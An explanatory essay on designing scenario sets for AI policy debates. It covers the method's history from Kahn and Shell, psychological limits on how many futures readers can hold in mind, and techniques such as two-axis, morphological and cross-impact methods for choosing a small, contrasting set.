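# Designing Scenario Sets for Policy Debates About the Future of AI

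## What scenario sets are and why AI policy debates use them

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, offered as a possibility, not a forecast. A scenario set is two or more such accounts written for readers to compare. Armies, oil companies and climate scientists have long used them to plan for conditions they could not predict. Governments (including Britain's), research institutes and campaigners now write them about artificial intelligence to inform or sway debates over what the law should require of AI developers and how soon. A set's design largely determines whether it helps people reason, persuades them or misleads them.

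### Scenarios and forecasts

The word "scenario" comes from film and theatre, where it means a sketch of a story with just enough detail to convey plot and character. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a federal report on the method, defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions that serves decisions under uncertainty. Forecasts also fit that definition, so the report adds four traits that scenarios usually have. They describe many features of a future at once, leave a great deal out, come in groups, and are presented with less confidence than forecasts. The difference in confidence is a matter of degree, since people who plan around a scenario have already judged it likely enough to be worth the effort.

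*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2047. This is a forecast because it gives the probability of an event happening by a certain date. An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, whether or not anyone wants it. For example, AI might speed up research inside a few laboratories for years while the wider economy barely changes.

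A normative scenario describes what its writers think should happen. For example, a group might describe a world in 2035 where inspectors check every large AI training run under a treaty, then work backward to find the steps that would lead there. Planners call this backcasting. People who badly want a goal may make it look too easy to reach, and the U.S. Climate Change Science Program cites Japan's war games of the Battle of Midway as a striking example. A branching scenario is one storyline that splits at a decision into two or more endings. *AI 2027*, a 2025 story of very rapid AI progress, has this form. A branching scenario can also be exploratory, or its writers can explore freely up to the split and then recommend one of the branches.

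### From Kahn to Shell

Scenario planning grew out of war games. In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers at RAND wrote sketches of international crises and had players respond to them, because a real crisis in the nuclear age might move too fast for anyone to think it through. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, extended the technique from war to the future of whole societies. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Kahn valued scenarios because they make analysts work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and because they expose the "branching points" where a critical choice changes the course of events. He also thought invented cases could partly make up for a lack of real ones in history.

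Critics objected that such stories might be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn replied that nobody uses a scenario to predict, and that a critic can hardly be sure a story departs from a future that has not happened yet. This reply is a little too convenient, since it would protect almost any story. But he also granted that particular scenarios can deserve the criticism even if the method does not, and he noted in passing that scenarios may be of little or no help with possibilities they leave out. That remark matters more for a set than for a single story. Readers find it hard to judge a set's coverage, meaning how much of the range of plausible futures it represents, because the missing futures are not on the page.

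Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where he and Edward Newland developed it from the late 1960s. Shell's planning system at the time looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Wack's (1985) main complaint about forecasts was that they are often right. They assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they work until conditions change, and then fail when a company needs them most. Wack argued that better forecasters would not solve this problem, and that managers had to accept uncertainty and use more than one scenario to reason about it.

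An early trial at Shell's French company showed that having several scenarios was not enough. The planners chose two critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course nobody knows. These were whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Crossing the two gave four scenarios, and this two-axis method is still a common way to build a set. According to Wack, the scenarios gave managers only obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. The trial helped indirectly, because studying how the uncertainties interacted showed the planners which developments were already certain, much as heavy rain on the upper Ganges makes a flood downstream certain within days. From then on, Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers saw the world.

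The planners also changed the meaning of "scenario". Millett (2014) points out in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn's scenario was a chain of events, whereas Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric described alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led to them. Published AI scenarios include both kinds, but only the first gives readers a series of steps to dispute.

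In September 1972, Shell's top managers saw Wack's scenarios of a coming oil supply disruption. The embargo followed in October 1973, and that sequence made the method famous. Wack was describing his own work, however, and even he reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, treats part of the later literature as myth-making.

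### Why the AI debate invites the method

Here, a deliberation is contested when the parties disagree about facts, values, and which futures deserve discussion. AI policy debates involve all three disagreements.

Sarma and colleagues try to explain why estimates differ so widely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Some of the spread comes from wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Yet much of the disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, and people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

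The review traces the gap to a few cruxes, which are questions whose answers change the forecast. They include whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, how fast such systems would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve once it did much of the work of AI research. Discussion does not reliably close the gap. In a forecasting tournament the review describes, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion.

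Experts can disagree even about a precisely worded question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. Legislators will often have to decide what to require of AI laboratories before events can settle such questions.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about policy. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation quite differently. Some researchers reject the question of when AGI will arrive. They argue that if AI remains expert at some tasks and poor at others, there is no single threshold called AGI whose arrival anyone could predict. The RAND review calls a long stagnation in AI plausible but does not develop that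 scenario in detail. This choice is defensible in a report on AGI forecasts, but a participant who expects the boom to stall would notice that the review neglects the outcome he considers likely.

RAND recommends that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios and stop optimising around a single date. The analogy is with defence planning, where military staffs prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and demands preparation. Sarma and colleagues would have planners prepare in the same way for a range of AI futures, including ones in which AGI arrives soon. The reasoning is sound within limits, but it rests on analogy and not on a trial of scenario sets in AI policy, and language models drafted most of the review's text under human direction and checking. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program gives similar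 advice for disagreements among the people writing a scenario set. If a disagreement survives careful examination, it advises them to keep each side as a separate scenario instead of choosing one, splitting the difference or using vague language.

Scenario sets work best for disagreements about facts. Two people can accept every event in four scenarios and still rank the scenarios in opposite orders, so a set can reveal a disagreement about values but not resolve it. Whoever chooses the scenarios has also already decided which futures deserve discussion.

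### Three jobs for a scenario set

One use of scenario sets is to find robust policies, which do acceptably well in all the scenarios considered, even if they are the best in none. Sarma and colleagues consider building government expertise in evaluating AI systems robust because it would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050. They think aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. Shell's planners ran a similar test in 1973, adding two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came five or fifteen years late to measure how much the company would regret having prepared early. There are fewer such clear examples in public policy. In *Useful global-change scenarios*, Parson (2008) found that the connection between climate scenarios and actual decisions was weak and indirect, and attributed this to the number and variety of people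 who might use the scenarios.

Scenario sets are also meant to give opponents a shared vocabulary. Hughes's review of the scenario literature distinguishes exercises whose content feeds directly into decisions from those meant to foster communication, where what people learn along the way matters more than the finished stories. Wack claimed this benefit for Shell, where managers at companies "from Finland to New Zealand" came to know what the planners meant by "the rapids", their image for the turbulent years ahead. The need is clear in AI policy. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. With agreed names for a few situations, they could at least see which one each of them had in mind. However, the parties to an AI debate lack the common employer and shared interest in its profits that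 Shell's managers had.

The last use of scenario sets is to persuade. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell used its scenarios to convince its own managers, Western governments and the public that the multinational oil company had a lasting role, when oil-producing states and environmentalists were questioning that role. Shell also shared early scenarios with British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

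A design that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another, as Shell's 1972 set shows. It had six scenarios in two families. The A family described a disruption of the oil supply and three responses to it. The B family assumed that enough oil would be available. Most of Shell's managers believed this at the time, and the planners built the B family to discredit the idea. One B scenario required ten years of low economic growth. Another, which the planners called "three miracles", required huge new reserves in every oil province at once, producing countries willing to deplete their fields to meet consumers' demand, and no war, accident or surge in demand while the world had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of the necessary finds at 30 percent in each province and very low in all of them together.

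The B family of scenarios was effective as persuasion but nearly useless as a test of policy. Wack says the presentation held top management's attention mainly because the B family undermined assumptions many of them relied on. But a company learns little from how its refineries would fare in a world that cannot occur. Shell's next step supports this view. It asked its operating companies to evaluate their strategies against two A scenarios and, as a check, only the mildest of the B family.

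The set would not have served as common ground either. Wack himself held that managers will reject a set unless it includes the outlook most of them already have, in a form they recognise. The 1972 set presented the outlook of those who believed in expansion as a string of miracles. A planner can present colleagues' views that way when he is confident they are wrong. An AI scenario set in which slow progress requires three miracles would also work well as advocacy, but a ministry could not use it to prepare for slow progress, and people who expect slow progress would have good reason to leave the debate.

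### The design choices

Most scenario exercises use between two and seven scenarios, according to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, and people most often propose three or four. Wack came to think that six had been far too many.

Scenario designers separately choose how much contrast to include, meaning how much the scenarios differ on the factors that matter. If the dispute is over who will control the technology, three scenarios that vary only the date of AGI have little contrast. Increasing the contrast usually requires more extreme scenarios, which are the hardest to keep plausible.

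Scenarios also vary in narrative detail, from a few numbers to a long story with characters and a plot. Kahn favoured detail because it exposes gaps in the analyst's thinking. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program wants enough detail for knowledgeable readers to find the story realistic, but not so much that they lose sight of the larger pattern, and it warns that a rich narrative can take many person-months to write. Names matter too, and Wack counted the lack of proper names among the faults of his 1972 set. A name can express a judgment as well as describe a scenario. For example, "three miracles" tells readers that the planners found that scenario implausible.

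Scenario teams have differed from the start on whether to assign probabilities. Millett records that Wilson's team at General Electric attached intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, while Wack's team at Shell attached none. Leaving probabilities out keeps readers from mistaking a scenario for a forecast, but it also leaves them to supply their own.

The last choice is who writes the set. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team picked from outside the leadership wrote three futures for the centre. In one, the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected the scenarios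 and wrote their own, which kept the old assumptions. Even so, the idea of linking NASA with outside partners later became part of the centre's strategy.

Shell's experience supports this. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), Shell's senior leaders had more ownership of its later scenarios, which had far deeper impact but were perhaps less farsighted. A public debate has no senior leaders who could adopt a set on everyone's behalf. The European Environment Agency observes that government work often has no single client, and that involving stakeholders and policymakers directly in the writing makes the results more credible.

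## How many futures people can keep in mind

The common advice is to write three to five scenarios. Mind Tools' *Scenario Planning*, a guide for managers, recommends four or five, with catchy names so that people will remember them. People often argue that larger sets overwhelm readers. Psychologists have measured several limits on what people can remember, imagine and reason about at once, but their studies used word lists, graphs and bouncing balls, which have little in common with a document that a committee can reread.

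### Where the advice comes from

Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, reviewed four decades of books and articles for advice on how many scenarios to use. He found recommendations ranging from two to six, and no empirical evidence to settle which number was best. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener wanted two or three, each built on a different view of the world. Peter Schwartz, who worked on scenarios at Shell after Wack, also favoured two or three, including one that would frighten managers into thinking again, but not so badly that they concluded they had no options. The French planners Philippe Durance and Michel Godet thought a limit of four too restrictive and preferred five or six.

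Bradfield lists Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, with Wack among those who think three scenarios are ideal, but the procedure van der Heijden published in 1996 uses the two-axis method, which always gives four. Some of the support for four may therefore come from the popularity of that method rather than from how many scenarios readers can keep in mind.

Wack's rule was to use never more than four scenarios and ideally three, according to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article about his work. Two of the three should describe quite different worlds, and the third should extend present thinking so that managers see how fragile it is. Shell's famous set of six had broken this rule. In his published case against large sets, Wack describes a well-known futurist presenting six scenarios to him. Wack called them "beautifully written, if complex" and, when pressed, "impenetrable".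 This is one expert's reaction to one set, and the complexity may have troubled him as much as the number.

Shell's experience also provides the closest thing to a comparison of set sizes. According to a passage from the book *Scenario Planning: Managing for the Future*, quoted on the blog Business901, the company tried sets of four, three and two scenarios. Four encouraged divergent thinking, three led people to expect that one was the forecast, and two let the planners develop very distinct worlds. These are planners' impressions, with no measure of what managers understood or decided. Surveys show only which set sizes are common. Linneman and Klein surveyed companies around 1980 and found an average of three scenarios: optimistic, pessimistic and most likely.

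The objections to small sets are mostly about how readers interpret the scenarios, rather than whether they can remember them. Ian Wilson of General Electric warned that readers would label two scenarios "good" and "bad", and three "low", "medium" and "high". Memory could justify only an upper limit, since anyone can remember two scenarios. Wilson and several others, including Mandel, did argue that too many scenarios overwhelm readers and blend together. Mandel also advised using enough scenarios to span the whole plausible range, but he gave no rule for cases where that takes more scenarios than readers can manage.

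### What the memory experiments measured

George Miller's 1956 paper popularized the finding that people can repeat about seven chunks from a list they hear. A chunk is anything the mind treats as one unit, such as a word instead of its separate letters. Miller was cautious. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people can also tell apart only six or seven categories when they judge things without a comparison.

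Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, arrived at a lower figure, which Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott (2024), in *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, give as three to five separate things. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a later article by Cowan, gives the same range for young adults. The 2001 paper drew on tests with words, numbers, abstract drawings and pictures of familiar objects. The limit looks similar for all of them once experimenters stop people from silently rehearsing words or relying on what they already know, so a scenario designer cannot double readers' capacity by putting half the material into pictures. Many ministers and officials have a lot on their minds and may therefore struggle more with new material.

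Psychologists still disagree about what kind of limit this is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. One holds that the mind has about four slots, so a person given more items loses some of them. This suggests that people would forget a fifth or sixth scenario. The other holds that all items share one pool of resources, so each added item makes every memory less precise. On this theory, there is no particular number at which a set becomes too large, and even a fourth scenario would make people's memory of the others less precise.

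In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) describes two experiments in which he gave participants word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word chosen at random. Participants made more errors with longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly words from elsewhere in the list and very rarely words that had not been on it. Oberauer concluded that longer lists impair memory for which item belongs where, but not memory for the items themselves.

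If the same holds for scenarios, readers of a large set will remember that one story contained an international treaty and another a collapse in AI investment, but they will put the treaty in the wrong story. This is plausibly what practitioners mean when they say that scenarios blend together. In a debate, a speaker who made this mistake could argue confidently from a scenario that isn't in the set.

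Remembering scenarios is easier than reasoning about why their outcomes differ. Suppose a licensing law prevents accidents when AI progress is slow but not when it is fast. Two variables then interact, the law and the speed of progress. If that pattern holds only when laboratories compete fiercely, three variables interact. The number rises to four if the pattern also depends on whether foreign laboratories obey the law, and to five if it depends on whether anyone can download the most capable models as well.

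In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked participants to interpret graphs of interactions like these. They chose the task because it requires considering all the variables together and is hard to split into smaller problems. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with five variables participants did no better than chance. Confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The university also quotes a warning that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task, leave something out and make the wrong decision, particularly under time pressure.

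This result is a limit on how many interacting uncertainties people can keep in mind, although people sometimes cite it as a limit on the number of scenarios. A scenario spares readers some of this work because its author has already fixed a value for each uncertainty, leaving only one combination to follow. The difficulty returns when readers ask why a policy works in one scenario and fails in another. If the two scenarios differ on five factors, any one of those factors, or several together, could be responsible. Even six scenarios would avoid this problem if they differed only in the speed of AI progress, but they would offer little contrast.

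### Imagining more than one future

Reading a scenario properly also means imagining what would happen next. The psychologists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman tested a very simple version of this ability in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), which reports nine experiments with 313 participants in all. In the basic task, people watched an animated ball bounce until it vanished, imagined the rest of its motion, and indicated when it would have hit the ground. With one ball, their answers were close to the correct time.

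With two balls, participants' behaviour changed. Balaban and Ullman compared the answers with two computer models, one that moved both balls at the same time and one that moved them one after the other. The second model fitted better. Further experiments ruled out slow button-pressing, noise in the answers and lack of motivation as explanations. Very strong cues that the balls belonged together reduced the effect but did not remove it. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* reports that the researchers had expected a limit of three or four, and that offering participants money for correct answers made little difference.

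Other work suggests that this limit of one applies to motion, not to everything people imagine. A researcher's article in Undark, a science magazine, describes experiments in which participants imagined several pictures in different places. The imagined pictures measurably affected perception until there were about three or four of them, although participants found them less vivid as the number grew. Readers can also imagine more than one thing in a scene. In *Object combination in mental simulations*, participants read a sentence about an animal with a tool and then saw a picture. They responded faster when both the animal and the tool matched the sentence than when only one did, even though they only had to check one.

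Unlike all these objects, which can exist together, scenarios exclude each other. *Object files encode possible object identities, but not possible locations* (Brody, Mazalik and Feiman, 2024) tested a situation closer to this. The researchers showed participants shapes on two moving discs, hid the discs behind a screen, and measured how quickly participants recognised the shapes afterwards. When the discs were the same colour, participants could not tell which was which after they reappeared, but they responded about as fast as when they could. This suggests that they had kept both possibilities active. The result held with a one-second delay, and the two experiments used data from 39 and 38 people.

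In the third experiment, with 42 people, one disc could be behind either of two screens. Participants were slower than when they knew where it was, and Brody and colleagues found no evidence that they had kept both locations in mind. They may have guessed one. So people seem able to hold some kinds of rival possibilities in mind but not others, at least over a second or two. That counts against a general rule that people can consider only one alternative, but the experiment can't determine how many scenarios an AI scenario set should contain.

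The ball experiments suggest that a person imagining how an export ban would play out in four futures will do it one future at a time. They are weaker evidence about the size of a set, because they give no reason to think that person couldn't get through four futures, or eight, if he had time and could write down each result before starting the next.

### When people have to invent the alternatives

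Some exercises ask participants to come up with the futures themselves, and asking for many can do harm. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as inevitable once its outcome is known. The usual remedy is to imagine how it could have turned out differently. They gave 56 students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had won. These students then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and estimated the probability of that outcome.

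Students who listed two ways gave the losing side a 45 percent chance on average. Those asked for ten gave it only 24 percent, although they had thought of more ways for it to win. A control group that did not know the result gave one side a 55 percent chance. Sanna and colleagues suggest that people draw a conclusion from how hard the task feels. The students asked for ten managed fewer than seven, and may have taken this difficulty as a sign that the war could have ended differently in only a few ways.

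A second experiment, with 79 students, measured the difficulty directly and asked how likely the actual winner would have seemed beforehand.

| What the students did | Average probability given to the actual winner |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed no alternatives | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, listed two | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, listed ten | 68% |

On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the median rating was 6 for listing ten thoughts and 3 for listing two. Asking for ten clearly increased hindsight bias, but asking for two did not clearly reduce it, since that group did not differ significantly from the students who listed none.

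Later, Sanna and Schwarz asked people for four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, they report that listing twelve again made the bias worse, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed. This supports the explanation, because listing twelve did not worsen the bias when people had another reason for finding it hard.

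These experiments concern past events and alternatives that people invent themselves, so they do not show that reading eight finished scenarios would backfire. They apply more directly to workshops. If a facilitator asks a panel of AI engineers for ten ways progress could stall before 2035, and the panel produces four quickly, struggles to add two more and gives up, its members may leave more certain that progress will continue than when they arrived. The facilitator would do better to ask for two or three, or to tell the panel beforehand that the task is hard because few of them have studied a stall in a technology.

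### From the laboratory to a written set

No experiment seems to have compared how well similar groups of people understand or use sets of three, five or eight full scenarios. Such an experiment would be harder to design than it sounds, because eight scenarios take longer to read than three of the same length, and shortening them to save time removes detail. A larger set also usually covers more possibilities, so its readers might make better decisions even if they remember less. For now, the case for three to five scenarios rests on practitioners' experience and an analogy with working memory.

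One obvious weakness of the analogy is that the memory experiments take the material away before testing people, while readers of a written set can turn back to it and don't need to remember everything. Keeping the material in view can make a large difference. In another of Balaban and Ullman's experiments, participants did far better when the two balls remained visible until they landed than when they had to imagine the motion, according to the Harvard Gazette.

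A whole story can also become a single chunk once people know it well. Shell's managers could say "the rapids" and recall the whole account without holding each part of it in mind. Morey and colleagues illustrate the importance of familiarity with a well-known experiment in which a stranger stops someone for a chat, two people carry a door between them, and a different stranger takes the first one's place. About half of the people tested do not notice. Nobody would miss the change if the first person were a close friend. Members of the public at a one-day meeting on AI policy may have no time to become familiar with five new scenarios.

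The limits matter most when people have to talk without the document in front of them. Analysts testing whether a policy is robust can work through a dozen scenarios in a spreadsheet over several weeks. A limit of about four is much more reasonable for legislators who want a shared vocabulary, because they need to recall every scenario in the middle of an argument.

Comparing scenarios also takes work, even when they are written down and familiar. A set of *n* scenarios contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Testing *m* policies against the set requires *n* × *m* judgements, each about how one policy does in one scenario.

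| Scenarios | Pairs to compare | Comparisons with one baseline | Cells for four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 32 |

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of cells. With four policies, adding an eighth scenario creates seven new pairs but only four new cells. If each cell or pair takes five minutes, a group could fill in the cells for five scenarios in an hour and forty minutes, and for eight in two hours and forty minutes. Discussing every pair would take fifty minutes with five scenarios and two hours and twenty minutes with eight.

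A group looking for a robust policy mostly needs the cells, which it can fill in without comparing the futures with one another. It can therefore use a larger set than a group that wants to understand how the futures differ. The latter can reduce the 28 comparisons to seven by comparing each of the other scenarios with a single baseline, such as Wack's extension of present thinking. But that baseline makes present expectations the standard for the rest, which will displease participants who think those expectations are wrong.

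### Names, tables and staged reading

These findings suggest several aids for readers, though the support is indirect because the experiments did not use scenario sets. The oldest aid is giving each scenario a name. Bradfield found several reasons in the literature for choosing names carefully, including that a short name reminds people of the whole story and starts conversations, but again found no empirical evidence. Van der Heijden wanted names that were memorable, new to the organisation, ideally no longer than three words, and expressive of what set each scenario apart. Mandel added that a name should not imply how likely the scenario is.

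The memory research supports this advice, with qualifications. A name can stand for a whole story only after people have learned the story, so they should see the name when they first read it, and the name should stay the same in every table and discussion. Morey and colleagues also advise linking new ideas to things the audience already knows, which is in tension with van der Heijden's wish for novelty. If a scenario about rivalry between two AI powers is called "Chip Cold War", people will grasp it at once, but they will also make assumptions its writers may not have intended, such as two stable blocs and a peaceful ending.

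A summary table addresses the errors that Oberauer found. Four scenarios that differ on five factors contain twenty facts, and a reader can know all of them and still attach them to the wrong scenarios. A table with one column per scenario and one row per factor shows which scenario each fact belongs to. It works best on a separate sheet, so that people can look at it while they talk. It cannot replace the stories, because it leaves out how one event leads to another.

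In staged reading, participants read one scenario, work out how each policy would fare in it, and write down their judgements before they open the next. They compare scenarios only after they have judged the policies in all of them. This procedure follows from the experiments on imagination and from Morey and colleagues' advice to break a task into small steps and finish each before moving on.

Participants can also compare scenarios in stages. Halford's results suggest starting with scenarios that differ on as few factors as possible. If two futures share the same speed of progress and the same laws, and differ only in whether laboratories compete or cooperate, participants who see a policy fail in only one of them can look to that difference for the reason. If a high-contrast set contains no such pair, the organisers can write a short variant of one scenario with a single factor changed,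 which avoids adding another full story to the set.

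## Choosing a few scenarios from many possible ones

However many scenarios readers can manage, the number of possible ones is usually far larger. Suppose a parliamentary committee wants a scenario set about AI in 2035 and agrees on five critical uncertainties, each in the form of a yes/no question:

1. Has AI progress been fast?
2. Do three or fewer companies build all the most capable models?
3. Is an international AI treaty in force?
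4. Can anyone download the most capable models?
5. Has AI caused a serious accident?

A string of five digits can represent each possible future, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In 11100, progress has been fast, a few companies dominate and a treaty is in force, but the best models are not available for download and there has been no serious accident. There are 2⁵ = 32 such strings. British government analysts started with the same number of combinations and cut them to five scenarios. Adding more uncertainties quickly makes the number of combinations unmanageable. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, point out that ten uncertainties with four possible values each give about a million combinations.

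### Two axes

Planners who use the two-axis method avoid the 32 combinations by crossing only two uncertainties and filling in everything else by intuition. Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe a project on the New England landscape that crossed local or global economic ties with low or high innovation in the use of natural resources. The project developed the four combinations into stories about the next 50 years.

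If the committee picks speed and the treaty as its axes, its four scenarios will cover every combination of their outcomes. But five uncertainties form ten pairs, and the method guarantees every combination for only one pair. The writers might put the accident in the scenario with fast progress and no treaty, because it makes the best story there. Readers would then never see what happens when an accident occurs under a treaty. Critics object that using two axes discards such interactions.

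Seeve and Vilkkumaa collect other objections. The four scenarios can seem obvious or simplistic, as Wack found at Shell's French company, and the focus on extremes can polarise people's thinking. When the list of factors is long, it may also be too hard to work out by intuition how all the remaining ones interact.

Fioretti (2025), in *The Structure of Scenarios*, objects that the two axes may not matter to the decision. He starts instead with the policies and maps each to its possible consequences. In his example, Mexico can cap water withdrawals or charge for water, and can combine either policy with more efficient irrigation. The two policies without more efficient irrigation share five consequences, as do the two with it. Policies from different pairs share only three or four. Fioretti concludes that the decision about irrigation has clearer consequences than the choice between a cap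 and a price. Planners who built their scenarios around caps and prices would have missed this.

The 2x2 method remains popular because it is easy to use and produces clearly different scenarios. It also gives participants a simple map that they can redraw from memory, which helps when the aim is a shared vocabulary. But *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* reports that planners interpret the method in significantly different ways, even within one school of scenario planning.

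### Ruling out combinations

Morphological analysis keeps the whole list of uncertainties. Analysts draw up a table in which each column lists the possible values of one uncertainty, and a scenario takes one value from each column. Experts then judge which pairs of values can occur together, so they don't need to inspect every combination. Seeve and Vilkkumaa give the example of a Finnish electricity company with six uncertainties, three with four possible values and three with three. That makes 1,728 combinations but only 183 pairs of values.

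Suppose the committee decides that a treaty and fast progress cannot occur together because a treaty takes too long to negotiate. This single judgement removes eight of the 32 futures, and it might be wrong. Seeve and Vilkkumaa warn that such a strict rule can discard interesting combinations because of one doubtful pair. They instead give each pair a consistency score, add up the scores in each combination, and keep perhaps the thousand combinations with the highest totals.

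Cross-impact balance, a related method, asks how strongly one development promotes or hinders another. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, use scores from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, analysts take each uncertainty in turn and add up the support that each of its possible values receives from the rest of the scenario. If *zᵢ* is the scenario's value for uncertainty *i*, and *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*) is the effect of *zᵢ* on value *l* of uncertainty *j*, then the total for *l* is

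Σ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*), summed over every *i* other than *j*.

The scenario is consistent if, for every uncertainty, the value it contains has the highest total or ties for it.

For example, suppose fast progress scores −2 for a treaty and +2 for no treaty, because diplomats cannot keep up. A serious accident scores +3 for a treaty and −3 for no treaty, and nothing else affects the outcome. With fast progress and no accident, the treaty scores lower than no treaty, so a scenario that includes it is inconsistent. With fast progress and an accident, the totals are +1 for a treaty and −1 for no treaty, so the treaty passes the test, though the scenario must also pass on the other four uncertainties. A flat ban on combining treaties with fast progress would have removed both scenarios.

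Because the method only adds up separate influences, it can't represent an influence that depends on other conditions, such as an accident that leads to a treaty only when a few companies dominate the industry. Ross and Ross also caution that a scenario that is consistent in this sense may not make a fully coherent story.

### Choosing for contrast

Hundreds or thousands of combinations can survive these tests, so analysts still have to choose a few. One way is to count the uncertainties on which two scenarios differ and look for a set in which even the most similar pair differs on many. The committee could choose these four:

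| Scenario | Progress | Companies building top models | Treaty | Best models downloadable | Serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | slow | many | no | no | no |
| 11100 | fast | few | yes | no | no |
| 00111 | slow | many | yes | yes | yes |
| 11011 | fast | few | no | yes | yes |

Four of the six pairs differ on three uncertainties, and the other two pairs differ on four. In any set of five scenarios, at least one pair would differ on fewer than three uncertainties.

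If five scenarios are built from five uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, at least one pair of scenarios must differ on two uncertainties or fewer. The five scenarios form ten pairs. An uncertainty separates the most pairs when it splits the scenarios three against two, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairs differ. Five uncertainties therefore produce at most 30 differences, an average of three per pair, so if no pair differed on fewer than three, every pair would differ on exactly three. But among any three scenarios, each uncertainty adds either zero differences, if all three agree, or two, if one disagrees with the others. The total for their three pairs must therefore be even, so it cannot be 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

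The same kind of counting gives the full trade between number and contrast for five yes/no uncertainties:

| Every pair differs on at least | Largest possible set |
|---|---|
| 5 uncertainties | 2 scenarios |
| 4 uncertainties | 2 scenarios |
| 3 uncertainties | 4 scenarios |
| 2 uncertainties | 16 scenarios |
| 1 uncertainty | 32 scenarios |

Adding a fifth scenario lowers the minimum difference from three to two, but the committee could then expand the set to sixteen without lowering it again. The sixteen strings with an even number of 1s form such a set. By this measure, four is a natural place to stop, and a committee that goes past four would need another reason to stop before sixteen, such as the limits of readers' memory or time.

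Real exercises have more uncertainties, more values and rules about consistency, so analysts search for the set by computer. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) proposes three ways to do this, including one based on distances between scenarios. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes a search that allows for uncertainty about how a group has framed its factors and what its members would consider diverse. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, used this method for regional scenarios about food security and environmental change.

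*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* identifies two common faults that such a search can correct. All the scenarios may stay close to business as usual, or the set may mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. When the researchers applied their method to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions storylines, they found that the storylines could have been more diverse. However, in the later paper *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) measured six major sets and found that they performed relatively well, although adding scenarios to cover more of the range could also make a set more redundant.

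High contrast can mislead readers, which is a less obvious drawback. In the committee's four scenarios, the best models are downloadable exactly when there is a serious accident, so a reader could easily conclude that open models cause accidents, although nobody on the committee said so. If the committee reversed every answer to the accident question, the distances between scenarios would stay the same, but accidents would happen only when companies kept their best models to themselves. The two sets are equally diverse, but campaigners for and against open models would care very much which one the committee published.

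Progress and market structure have the same problem, because fast progress always comes with a few dominant companies.
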